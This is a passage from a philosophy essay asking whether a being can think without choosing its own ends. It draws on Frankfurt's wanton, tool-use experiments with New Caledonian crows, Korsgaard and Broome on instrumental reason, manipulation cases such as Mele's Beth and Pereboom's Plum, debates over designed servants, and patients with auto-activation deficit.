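O'Brien's methods are indirect too, though much more brutal. Interrogators question Winston for ten or twelve hours at a time and humiliate him to destroy his power of arguing and reasoning. O'Brien shows him a photograph that proves the Party has lied, burns it, and says that it never existed. After enough pain, Winston can no longer count the fingers and says honestly that he doesn't know how many there are, which O'Brien calls an improvement. Finally, a machine gives him a painless shock that leaves "a large patch of emptiness" in his mind. For perhaps thirty seconds he believes whatever O'Brien suggests, and he briefly sees five fingers. Orwell invented all this, so it isn't evidence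 that anybody could do it. But even in the novel, O'Brien's suggestion works only after he has damaged Winston's ability to check it.

Williams considered a man who has strong evidence that his son has drowned and wants to believe the boy is alive. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he might go to a hypnotist. Because beliefs are connected, he would also have to forget the evidence, and then anything else that might lead him back to it. Orwell's Party has the same problem on a larger scale, and employs a ministry to rewrite old newspapers.

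Kant's argument doesn't rule out indoctrination, because it only concerns what a reason can *knowingly* accept from outside. A man who has heard only one side of a question all his life regards his opinions as his own conclusions, and to some extent they are, since he drew them from the evidence he had. He may be badly misinformed, but he is still thinking. Indoctrination can also change what people want, but that is a separate matter.

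It is less clear that Winston is thinking during those thirty seconds. Orwell writes that two and two could have been three as easily as five. Someone who accepts any number O'Brien mentions, and drops it as soon as he mentions another, cannot use the number to work anything out. He probably has no belief about how many fingers there are. So losing all independent judgement, unlike losing all control over the purpose of one's work, does seem to threaten the ability to think.

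The Party cannot treat everyone this way. Elsewhere in the novel, a forbidden book explains that two and two might make five in religion or politics, but have to make four when someone designs a gun or an aeroplane. The Party's engineers have to work out the sums for themselves, even though they have no say in whom the guns are for.

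## Animals and people who never question their desires

The capacity version of the necessity thesis holds that a thinker must be able to choose its ends. The engineers in Orwell's novel have no say in whom the guns are for, but they could still question their purposes, as could the accountant, the clerk and Frederick Douglass, so all of them are poor counterexamples. A dog is a better candidate. It wants its dinner, but it has never asked whether dinner is worth wanting, and it probably couldn't. If a being like that can think, the capacity version is false.

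### Frankfurt's wanton

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described human beings who resemble the dog in this respect. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In one of his examples, retold in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, a psychologist who treats drug addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that she can understand her patients, but she doesn't want to take it. She has a second-order desire, but she doesn't want the craving to move her to act. Someone who does want a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton.

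Frankfurt compares two addicts. Both crave the drug, and both may also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants the second desire to prevail and feels defeated when it doesn't. The wanton addict can have the same conflict, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Frankfurt point out, but he has no preference about which desire prevails.

Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict might spend a week learning a pharmacy's closing routine before he breaks in, but he never asks whether the craving should control his life.

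Frankfurt denies that the wanton is a person, but not that he has a mind. According to *The Idea of the Person* (2020), Frankfurt rejected P. F. Strawson's definition of a person as, roughly, something with both states of consciousness and a body, because it includes some animals. That objection works only if those animals are conscious. He counted all nonhuman animals, and young children, as wantons. According to the MIT notes, his use of "person" is a bit stipulative, since most of us would still call an adult a person even if he had no second-order volitions. That dispute is about the word "person", and both sides can agree that the wanton has desires and plans how to satisfy them.

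A wanton would be a good counterexample to the capacity version only if he were unable either to reflect on his desires or to evaluate his ends. Frankfurt allows that the wanton addict may be unable to reflect on his desires, or may simply not bother. If he doesn't bother, he is like Wolff's obedient official, who has a capacity he fails to use. A person can also evaluate an end without thinking about her desires. A woman who has never asked whether ambition should move her may still ask whether fame is worth having.

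The wanton also bears on what makes an end one's own. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict makes the desire to stay clean more truly his own by siding with it. The wanton sides with neither of his desires. His craving still counts as his own end under the ownership version, which does not require him to side with it. If it did, he would have no ends of his own, and his careful burglary would show that a being can think without them.

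### Crows behind a screen

Animals are the most plausible real wantons, so it matters how well they can reason. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) tested whether these crows, which use stick tools in the wild, can plan several steps ahead. In a metatool problem, a crow has to use one tool to get another.

The researchers caught fourteen wild crows and built a wooden screen with compartments on different sides, so that a crow could see into only one at a time. They also used a horizontal tube that a crow could pull things out of with a stick, and a clear box with a platform that collapsed when a crow dropped a stone on it.

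In the stick problem, one compartment held a tube containing a stone, another a tube containing a stick, and a third a platform with meat. The crow had a minute to look around. Then an experimenter put a short stick in a small fourth compartment, and the crow had to use it to get the stone, then carry the stone to the platform to release the meat. If the crow used the short stick on the tube containing the other stick, the experimenter ended the trial. The stone problem was the reverse. The crow started with a stone, and the meat was in a tube that only a stick could reach.

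To pass, a crow had to get 16 of 20 trials right. A crow that guessed between two options would pass about six sets of 20 in every thousand.

The second experiment mixed both problems with "shortcut" trials. In these, the crow started with a stone and could use it to get the meat directly, while the other two devices held useless sticks. A crow that had only learned to use its first tool to get a second one would make a mistake. In the third experiment, both intermediate devices held the same tool, so the crow had to remember which device its starting tool would work on.

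| Problem | Crows tested | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, stick | 14 | 11 |
| First experiment, stone | 14 | 4 |
| Second experiment, mixed | 8 | 4 |
| Third experiment, stick | 3 | 3 |
| Third experiment, stone | 3 | 1 |

Birds had solved long tool problems before. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven captive crows on tasks that needed up to three tools in sequence, but they warned that several mechanisms could produce such behaviour. A crow might keep going because it sees each movement bring the food closer, which psychologists call a perceptual-motor feedback loop. It might have learned a chain of habits in which finishing one step triggers the next, or it might have found the answer by trial and error.

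Gruber and colleagues argue that their screen rules these out, because the crow had to choose where to take its first tool while it could not see the other stages. They also checked that crows were not deciding on the way. In 2017 they let crows carry a tool to a device, look at it and go elsewhere. When they excluded trials in which crows did this, one crow still chose correctly in 12 of 14 trials and another in 14 of 18. In 2018 they counted looking and leaving as an error.

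Gruber and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, and *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a later review, agrees. That seems a little strong. The crows had a lot of training, with an average of 30.7 errors in the second stage alone, and some of those that passed the main tests needed more than 40 trials, in which they could have learned from their failures. A crow called Saturn got 20 out of 20 on the first stick problem and then failed the mixed one. It may have learned to take the stick to wherever the stone was, which requires a good memory but not a plan that includes getting the meat. The success of the four crows that passed the mixed problem is harder to explain this way. Gruber and colleagues themselves leave open whether the crows represented the whole route or only the main decision points.

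Even on a cautious reading, a successful crow remembered what was behind the screen and used that to decide what to do with a stick. This is at least a simple form of instrumental reasoning. A later study, *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, provides similar evidence, although it tested only four birds. Three of them varied their choice of object depending on which device they had seen someone set up.

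None of these experiments tested whether crows can evaluate their ends. The end was always food, and the researchers assumed the crows wanted it. A defender of the capacity version could therefore say that crows do evaluate their ends in some way nobody has noticed, but she would need evidence. A crow's preference for meat over dog biscuits would not be enough, because an animal can want one thing more than another without asking whether either is worth wanting. If she counted such preferences as autonomy of purpose, hardly any animal would lack it, and the thesis would no longer exclude much.

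### Whether action needs language

Donald Davidson, a founder of modern philosophy of action, would have said that the crow has no thoughts. According to Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, Davidson suggested in 1982 that animals lack the mental states behind action because they lack language. Roughly, he held that a believer must grasp the possibility of being mistaken, and that only language makes this possible. He discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak when the cat has gone up a maple. We say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson thought we had no good way to answer further questions about the beliefs of a creature that cannot speak, such as whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight.

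Davidson's argument makes thought depend on language, not on choosing ends. By his standard, a crow that chose its own purposes would still have no thoughts unless it could talk. The wanton addict can talk, so Davidson's objection to animal thought doesn't apply to him.

Being able to say the words "Is this worth wanting?" is not enough to make someone able to evaluate his ends. A man might say them, and even agree that the answer is no, without any effect on what he pursues. This is an objection to an argument a defender might use to connect the two issues, that anyone with a language can ask the question and so can evaluate his ends.

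The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that views like Davidson's over-intellectualise agency. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that agency is much older than belief or intention. He defines an action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central capacities and not just from one of its parts (quoted in Pollon). A paramecium, a single-celled organism, turns its body so that its gullet faces its food, and Burge counts its eating as an action. He doesn't count protein passing through its membrane as an action, because the paramecium as a whole isn't doing anything. Shivering and sneezing involve the whole animal, but Burge classes them as passive because they don't normally come from its central capacities.

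Pollon objects that Burge never says what the central capacities of a single cell are. They might be whatever the nucleus controls, but the nucleus regulates nearly everything a cell does, so all its behaviour would count as action. Pollon concludes that Burge's account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. This is a good objection to Burge's claims about paramecia but a weaker one to his claims about crows, because crows have a central nervous system and we can at least start to sort out which of their movements it controls.

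Burge's primitive agents need no mental states. In his view, an organism first represents the world when it perceives things. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) reports that he attributes perception to human infants and a large number of animals. Schwarz notes in *Review of Tyler Burge* that a perceiver attributes properties to objects and can do so without language. If Burge is right, a crow that sees a stone in a tube has a mental state, whether or not it can plan. The capacity version, taken as a claim about all mental states, would then be false even if habit explained every result from the crow experiments.

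### Korsgaard on taking the means

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard argues that the instrumental principle (that we should take the means to our ends) cannot be the only principle of practical reason. Her argument is about reasoning, which is different from having mental states.

The argument starts from the premise that if reason requires something of us, we must be able to fail to do it. Korsgaard develops this point in her lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999), where she distinguishes irrationality from making a mistake. A man who mixes a martini with white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a mistake, but he has not violated any principle of practical reason, because his choice makes sense given what he believes.

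A man with a bad tooth says he wants to save it and knows that only a dentist can do so, but he stays at home because he is afraid of the drill. He seems irrational. But if a person's end is simply whatever his strongest desire moves him to pursue, then this man's end was to avoid the drill, and staying at home was an excellent means to it. On this account, nobody could ever knowingly fail to take the means to an end. The failure would prove that he had a different end, so the instrumental principle would only describe what people do.

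The man is irrational only if saving the tooth was still his end when his fear proved stronger. He must have committed himself to that end in a way that gives it authority over him even when he doesn't feel like acting on it. Korsgaard thinks that a desire cannot have this authority just because he feels it, since he feels the fear as well. The instrumental principle doesn't determine what his ends should be, so he also needs a principle that determines which of the two he ought to act on. Korsgaard concludes that there is no purely instrumental rationality, and that even the requirement to take the means to one's ends depends on the agent's autonomy.

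This is close to Kant's view in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that the capacity to set oneself any end whatsoever distinguishes humanity from animality. Instinct gives an animal its ends, while a human being can make something her end by choosing it. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, Korsgaard holds that being rational also confers value on the projects we take up. That would explain where the man's commitment to his tooth gets its authority.

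Kant thought that animals have minds even though, unlike humans, they do not set ends. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he rejected Descartes's view that animals are machines and said that they act on representations, as we do.

Two objections to Korsgaard's argument are particularly relevant to the wanton. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, points out that people can be very good at pursuing ends they think they ought not to pursue, which he calls cleverness. A man on a diet may decide to eat the cake he has sworn off, remember where his wife hid it, and fetch a chair to reach the shelf. If he forgot the chair, he would seem to be making an error of reason, even though he disapproves of eating the cake.

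In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay (2023) agrees that an instrumental norm would presuppose further norms, but he takes this as a reason for followers of Hume to doubt that there is an instrumental norm at all. Without one, people would still work out how to get what they want, and would usually do it, because they want it, but they wouldn't be obeying a command of reason.

### Broome's formula

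John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, has a way to keep the instrumental requirement without saying anything about which ends are worth pursuing. He set it out in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005), which is a response to Joseph Raz and not to Korsgaard, but it also serves as a reply to her. Without its technical details, his formula is:

Rationality requires that (if you intend E, and you believe that M is necessary for E, then you intend M).

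Rationality doesn't require a person to intend a means that she believes will come about anyway. Suppose the Queen must be awake at six to catch a plane at ten. If she is getting up at five to feed her corgis, she can rationally intend to catch the plane without intending to be awake at six. Broome's full formula therefore applies only if she believes that the means, M, will not happen unless she intends it.

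The brackets matter more, because they mean that rationality requires the whole conditional, which a person can satisfy either by intending M or by giving up E. (They could also stop believing that M is necessary, but not just by deciding to.) The formula doesn't imply that a person who intends E has a reason to do M. Broome thinks intending an end would be far too easy a way to acquire reasons, since the end might be "pointless, stupid or harmful".

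In an extreme example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a madman intends to start a nuclear war and knows that he must press a certain button to do it. Broome's requirement rules out intending to start the war while not intending to press the button. The requirement doesn't count in favour of pressing the button, because the madman can also comply by giving up his intention to start the war.

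Raz argued that if there are two ways to comply with a reason, we have a reason to take each of them. Broome offers a counterexample. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the food in front of you would achieve that, and so would killing yourself, but it doesn't follow that you have any reason to kill yourself.

The man with the bad tooth violates Broome's requirement if he still intends to save the tooth. We can call him irrational without assuming that the tooth has authority over him or is worth saving. We do have to assume, as Korsgaard says, that intending something is more than strongly desiring it. But a person can intend something by having a settled plan to do it, without endorsing it, and the man with the cake has such a plan.

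Korsgaard could ask why the wanton should care about being rational in this sense. In 2005, Broome considered it an open question whether we have a reason to do what rationality requires, and Broome (2007) still found no satisfactory argument that we do. So his formula gives a standard but doesn't explain its authority, as Korsgaard wanted to do. That may be a serious gap in a theory of what we ought to do, but it matters much less to whether the wanton can reason, because he can meet or fail to meet a standard without accepting that it has authority over him.

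### Giving up an end

Broome's formula might seem to bring back the requirement that a thinker be able to choose its ends. If one way to comply with the formula is to give up the end E, then perhaps anyone subject to it must be able to give up ends, which is a large part of what the capacity version demands.

Most of the ends that people give up in this way are not final ends, though. Suppose the wanton addict learns that the pharmacy has a new alarm, which he could disable only with tools he isn't willing to buy. He abandons the burglary but still wants the drug, just as a crow that gives up on a tube still wants the meat. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, considers this flexibility about means a mark of acting for reasons. An animal with no concept of a reason can still try one means, fail, and try another, which requires it to revise its means but not its end.

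A wanton can give up a final end without evaluating it. On his way to buy drugs, he might smell frying onions, realise how hungry he is, and go to eat instead. He no longer intends to buy the drugs, so he does not violate the requirement by failing to get them. But his hunger has replaced his desire for the drugs, and he has no view about whether it should have.

A being with a single final end that it could never give up could still satisfy Broome's formula by taking the necessary means every time. It would be irrational by that formula only if it could not bring itself to take them. People get stuck like this too. Some can neither write their novel nor give up the idea of writing it, and they think about it constantly.

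Korsgaard doesn't claim that a being without autonomy has no mind. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says a lower animal engages in conscious activities, although it is not conscious of them. Her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) argues that we have duties to animals, partly because things can be good or bad from their point of view. She distinguishes intelligence, which allows an animal to learn from experience and solve problems, from reason, which allows a being to ask whether its grounds for believing or doing something are good. By this standard, the crows are intelligent but not rational.

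Her argument about the instrumental principle is therefore about reason. If it is sound, only a being that can set its own ends is bound to take the means to them, so the crow is not bound. But *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* calls the question of what would achieve an end theoretical, because it is about what is the case. A being can get the answer right or wrong even if it is not required to act on it. The man who put vinegar in his martini was mistaken about what was in the glass, though he violated no principle of practical reason. A crow that takes its stick to the wrong tube may likewise be mistaken about what is behind the screen without violating any such principle.

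## People whose goals were implanted

A crow gets its goals from nature. Philosophers have also imagined human beings who get their goals from other people, through brain surgery or by being designed to have them, and who never find out. Unlike the clerk at gunpoint, these people do exactly what they want, but the way they came to want it is suspect.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known example comes from *Autonomous Agents* (1995) by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works hard at research, teaching and even committee work, because she values this work above nearly everything else. Beth has other interests and does only what she must. Their dean wants Beth to work as hard as Ann. He has psychologists find out why Ann is so industrious, then has neuroscientists secretly give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up eager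 to work, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she approves of them.

Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Both women would now give the same reasons for working late, so he has to look for the difference in their pasts. Ann formed her values over years in which she could have questioned them. Bales (2024) explains in *Against Willing Servitude* that, on Mele's account, an outside influence takes away autonomy when it compels someone to have a desire, but not when it merely causes her to have it. The dean's team compelled Beth because they bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and implanted values she cannot in practice get rid of.

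Harry Frankfurt, who described the wanton, thought that the origin of a person's desires makes no difference. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him on a man who is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on: "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the man's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of his psychology, since otherwise they are not genuinely his. He is writing about moral responsibility, not autonomy in general, but by his test Beth's values are now as much hers as Ann's are Ann's, if the dean's team did a thorough job.

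Mele answers with a more disturbing example. A woman who worked for years to become exceptionally kind receives a ruthless killer's values overnight and acts on them the next morning. Intuitively, she doesn't seem responsible, although Mele allows that some people will ultimately disagree. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* sides with Frankfurt and argues that how someone acquired her values is largely irrelevant to whether we can blame her.

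Mele and Frankfurt both assume that Beth thinks. The dean wanted the operation to make her produce more philosophy, which she could not do if it left her unable to follow an argument. They disagree about whether her thinking serves values that are properly hers.

Beth's case refutes the claim that a person can think in the service of a goal only if she chose that goal or could give it up. That claim is narrower than the necessity thesis. Her case doesn't refute the exercise version of the thesis, because she set herself plenty of ends before the operation. It isn't clear that it refutes the capacity version either, because even if she can't give up her new devotion to philosophy, she might still be able to question other ends, such as her loyalty to a difficult sister.

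### Four versions of Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell, uses manipulation to argue for a more ambitious claim, that nobody deserves blame for anything if earlier causes determine everything we do. His main argument against compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, uses four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. In the version in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the stories run roughly as follows.

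1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by something like radio. They directly produce every one of his states from moment to moment, and make him reason selfishly about White.
2. The neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they have programmed him to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time, with the result that he decides to kill her.
3. Rigorous training in childhood gave Plum the same selfish way of reasoning before he could do anything about it.
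4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* lists what the four Plums have in common. Plum acts in character, since he is often selfish, and his desire to kill is not irresistible. He wants to have the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. He would have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he often restrains himself for moral reasons when he has less to gain. Compatibilists have proposed each of these as a mark of responsible action.

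Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum is not to blame in the story where neuroscientists control him. He then argues that no difference between one story and the next is important enough to make Plum blameworthy, so the ordinary Plum is not to blame either. One can resist this argument at several points, but it is about whether Plum deserves blame, and it depends on his deliberating in every story. Otherwise a compatibilist could say that Plum lacks something ordinary people have.

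### Whether Plum is an agent

In one of Pereboom's cases, neuroscientists control a man named Plum from moment to moment. Pereboom says that they directly produce Plum's every state, and also that Plum regulates his own behaviour. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010) asks how both can be true.

Suppose the ordinary Plum thinks at nine o'clock that White's death would make him rich, and a minute later concludes that he should kill her. His first thought helps to cause his second. In the controlled Plum, the neuroscientists produce the thought about money with one button and the decision with another. They could have produced a thought about lunch instead of the decision, and his earlier thought about money would not have prevented this. Demetriou calls this suppressive manipulation and concludes that its victim is not an agent.

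Pereboom had answered an earlier objection of this kind by saying that a manipulated man's mental states might be exactly like a normal man's. Demetriou grants this, and even that the controlled Plum has a unified consciousness. She says he still isn't an agent, because none of his states brings about the next one.

The philosopher Michael McKenna suggested that the neuroscientists might work like a prosthesis, usually giving Plum the state he would have had anyway. Demetriou replies that whether Plum is an agent depends on why they give him that state. If Plum's last thought makes them press the button, they are only an unusual link in his own train of thought, and he is an agent. If they choose freely and happen to pick the same states, he is not an agent, even though nobody could tell the two Plums apart by watching them.

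This seems right, though it sounds odd. An animated film can show an accountant adding seven and five and writing down twelve, but the animator did the sum, and the picture of the seven and the five doesn't cause the picture of the twelve.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom revises the story. He now accepts that constant manipulation is open to the objection that Plum isn't an agent, and he credits this objection to Demetriou and several others. In the new version, the neuroscientists press a single button just before Plum begins to reason about White. This makes him more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Pereboom compares the effect with that of bad news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents.

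He supposes, with invented numbers, that Plum needs 15 units of selfishness to decide to kill White and that the equipment can produce at most 15. If Plum had just received a larger pay rise than he expected, he would have needed 16 and would have let White live. This Plum's decision therefore depends on what else he knows and feels, whereas nothing the constantly controlled Plum thought affected what he did next.

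Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a person doesn't exercise intentional agency in a process in which someone directly manipulates them. If this applies even to a single press of a button, killing White is not fully Plum's own action, even though he had to reason his way to it.

### The Martian marionette

Christopher Peacocke, a British philosopher, described a more extreme case of outside control in *Sense and Content* (1983). A body looks like a human being's, but a computer on Mars controls all its movements by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human being with a given history would do in response to any given stimulation, and it moves the body according to the matching entry. Peacocke denies that this marionette has beliefs or desires, even though it would behave like a person in every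 situation.

Only one of the marionette's two unusual features seems to matter. The other is its distance from its controller, which need not prevent it from having a mind. In Daniel Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons put Dennett's brain in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio, and he goes on thinking, though he is no longer sure where he is.

The list is a better explanation. The marionette can say that it took an umbrella because it expected rain, but nothing in the body or the computer expected rain and worked out what to do about it. Someone or something may have done that work when the list was compiled. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the principle that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who took a different view: if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker of a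 language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of what the words mean, however different its internal mechanisms were.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* considers a harder case, a robot whose brain is the population of China, with people passing signals to one another as parts of a brain do. The whole system has the same pattern of causes and effects as a human being. Functionalists define mental states by their place in such a pattern, so they should say that the system has mental states like ours. Many people have a strong intuition that it doesn't. If it does, those states belong to the whole system and not to the robot body, just as the thoughts in Dennett's story were not produced by his arms and legs.

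### Replacing goals and replacing processing

The cases of Beth and the marionette suggest that a person can still think after her goals are replaced, but not after the processing that leads from her goals and perceptions to her actions is replaced, even if her body goes on moving and talking as before.

Suppose we change Plum's story so that the neuroscientists leave all his goals as they were but choose each of his states themselves, always picking one that serves those goals. Plum would lose the connections between his thoughts, which Beth still has even though she has lost many of her goals. If Demetriou is right, Beth can still reason and Plum can't, as the dividing line predicts.

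The line needs some adjustment, though. A surgeon might replace a damaged part of Plum's brain with a device that responds to his other thoughts just as the old tissue did. Some of his processing would then be artificial, but each state would still depend on the earlier ones, so by Demetriou's reasoning he would still be an agent. Breaking this dependence is what destroys his thinking, regardless of who made the parts.

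Goals and processing are also hard to separate completely. Mele defines valuing something as being motivated towards it and believing it to be good, so the dean's team must have changed some of Beth's beliefs to change her values. Pereboom's single button changes how heavily Plum weighs his own interests, which is part of how he reasons. Both can still think after these limited changes. But if the dean's team gave Beth a new set of goals every five seconds, she would never finish an argument, even though they changed only her goals. There are probably cases in between where nobody could give a definite answer about whether the person can think.

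The line is also more convincing for reasoning and agency than for mental life in general. The constantly controlled Plum might have a headache, or even a series of vivid thoughts, without thinking anything through.

A defender of the capacity version can accept all this but explain it differently. Destroying all of a person's processing also destroys her ability to evaluate her ends, and the defender will say that this is why no thinker remains. The marionette fits both explanations. Beth is better evidence for the dividing line, but she may still be able to evaluate at least some of her ends. The deciding case would be a being that can reason from its goals to its actions but cannot reconsider the goals themselves.

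### Designed from the start

Someone who designs a being from scratch has no earlier values to overwrite. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagines a goddess called Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out how to assemble a zygote that, once placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man called Ernie, who will deliberate rationally and then bring the event about. She places the zygote in Mary and never interferes again.

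Mele's zygote argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of how his zygote came to exist. The second is that in a deterministic universe, no difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one matters to responsibility. If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything. Mele presents the argument as a challenge to compatibilists but does not endorse it. Many compatibilists reject the first premise.

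Ernie's case would not settle whether a being must be able to choose its own purposes in order to think, because he could reconsider his. Diana's plan might require him to give up law for medicine at twenty-five, after months of thinking about what is worth doing. He would then have reconsidered his goals as thoroughly as anyone does, exactly as she had calculated. If determinism means that he was never able to choose his goals, the same is true of everyone else in his universe.

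A being designed to want to serve is a more promising case. Petersen (2007) argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* that if we could make artificial creatures about as intelligent as we are, it could be permissible to make some that want to work for us. Petersen defends this view more fully in *Designing People to Serve*, imagining a machine called the Person-o-Matic that can build a person out of metal or biological molecules with whatever basic desires the customer orders. It could make a person who gets the same pleasure from the look and smell of clean, folded laundry that evolution made human beings get from a good meal. Petersen finds it hard to say whom this would wrong.

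Steve Torrance argued that a purpose which comes from a designer is not the thing's own. Petersen replies that on this view, if God turned out to have designed us, we would not be people. He also points to Labrador retrievers. Breeders selected them to enjoy fetching, but anyone who has thrown a stick for one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch. This is a good defense of the ownership version, because it suggests that a purpose can come from a designer and still be more than a derived purpose if the being that has it comes to care about it.

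### Bales against willing servants

Bales thinks it would be wrong, other things being equal, to create such servants, and he makes his opponent's case as attractive as he can. The servants he imagines are about as cognitively sophisticated as human beings. They enjoy their work, nobody asks them to do anything immoral, and they are free to leave. They had no earlier desires for their makers to overwrite. But all their desires relate to their service, and Bales argues that this impairs their autonomy.

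Part of Bales's objection concerns what these servants want. A servant of this kind vacuums because someone wants a clean room and drives because someone wants to go somewhere. It resembles the clerk who tried to work out which hotel her employer would prefer, but without her wish to get home by six. Bales compares it with a wife in an example of Thomas Hill's, who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. Hill thought that she lacked self-respect, though unlike the servant she presumably still has some wishes of her own.

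The rest of the objection concerns where the desires came from. By Mele's standard, the makers have compelled their servants to want to serve, because the servants are psychologically unable to give up the desire. Bales prefers to say that the makers disrespect the servants' agency by directing it entirely toward the makers' own wishes. He doesn't object to design itself. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him, and he sees little wrong with breeding Labradors, which have many desires that are no use to anybody else and often want to keep fetching after their owners want to stop throwing.

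Petersen argues against objections that depend on origins. Natural selection might one day produce people who love nothing more than making others happy. It would be strange to deny that they were free, and the Person-o-Matic could build an exact copy of one of them. Petersen thinks the copy would be just as free as the original. Bales can deny this because he assumes that a person's history affects her autonomy, though he admits that this is controversial. Frankfurt and Mele had much the same disagreement about Beth. Bales's complaint that the servants lack self-respect doesn't need that assumption about history, because it would also apply to beings who had evolved to want only to serve.

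One might also object that the servants have nothing to complain about, since they would probably never have existed otherwise. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

### What the dispute presupposes

Petersen and Bales have something to argue about only if the servants would have minds, because nobody can wrong a mindless machine by making it work. Their debate therefore presupposes that something can think without having chosen its final ends, which is incompatible with the exercise version. As Bales describes them, the servants also cannot in practice give up the ends their makers chose, so his paper presupposes that the capacity version is false too, at least if "able" has its ordinary meaning. The ownership version is compatible with both positions, because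 the servants do want to serve.

Debating the ethics of a situation doesn't show that the situation is possible. People can argue well about whether it would be wrong to travel back to 1920 and steal their grandfather's savings without giving us any reason to think that time travel is possible. Bales acknowledges that he is assuming his servants would matter morally. A defender of the capacity version can answer that Bales has described something impossible. In her view, anything as intelligent as a human would be able to question its service, and a device that could not would have no thoughts, as David Deutsch would say of a program that cannot help playing chess.

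Careful philosophers find such servants conceivable, but this is only weak evidence that the description contains no contradiction, because people can overlook one. Mathematicians tried for centuries to find a way to trisect any given angle with a ruler and compass, and nobody proved until 1837 that it can't be done.

Petersen argues that minds with designed ends can think. If natural selection could produce thinking people who live to help others, then an exact copy of one should think too. But Mele reports that on Donald Davidson's view, a copy that sprang into existence fully formed would have no thoughts at first, because of how it came to exist. Davidson would say this about an exact copy of anyone, including the most independent person alive, so his objection doesn't depend on who chose the copy's ends.

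Even if the copying argument succeeds, it has no bearing on the capacity version. Petersen thinks a person must be able to reflect on their desires and reconsider them, and he expects his servants to be able to do so. Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on his hunger, and a servant might do the same with its love of laundry. The servants Petersen defends therefore seem to have much of the ability that the capacity version requires. Bales's paper only assumes that there are servants who lack it.

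## Patients who cannot begin to act and patients who cannot move

Nobody has built the servants that Bales imagines, but neurologists have treated people who do almost nothing unless somebody else gets them started. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), by the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues, describes a young man who had suffered brain damage after a wasp sting. They reported that his intellect and emotions were almost normal but that he had a "mental vacuum", as though he had lost whatever sets mental life going. Laplane later called the condition auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions and control movement.

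These patients are real, unlike Aristotle's natural slave, and if they have only the purposes other people give them, they are a better test of the necessity thesis than the accountant, who always had purposes of her own.

### Waiting for a push

Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, define the syndrome as a deficit in the spontaneous activation of mental processing, which external stimulation can completely reverse. The patients are awake, can move, and answer questions sensibly, but if left alone they may sit in the same place all day. Bernard Baars's review *Empty mind* (2002) retells some of the cases. A businessman stung by a wasp, apparently the same patient as in 1981, did almost nothing all day, yet he could play high-level bridge when stimulated. Another man spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move.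 A third lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth, and explained that he was waiting for a light.

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a more dangerous case. On a hot day Mr. M dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes, stopped, breathed out and sank. He realised he was drowning and knew a few strong kicks would bring him back up, but he couldn't bring himself to make them. His daughter dived in after him, and seeing her roused him enough to push himself to the surface. He told his family he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. He had two large brain tumours, one pressing on his basal ganglia. Within weeks he was spending whole days in bed, and his wife said he would have starved if she hadn't intervened.

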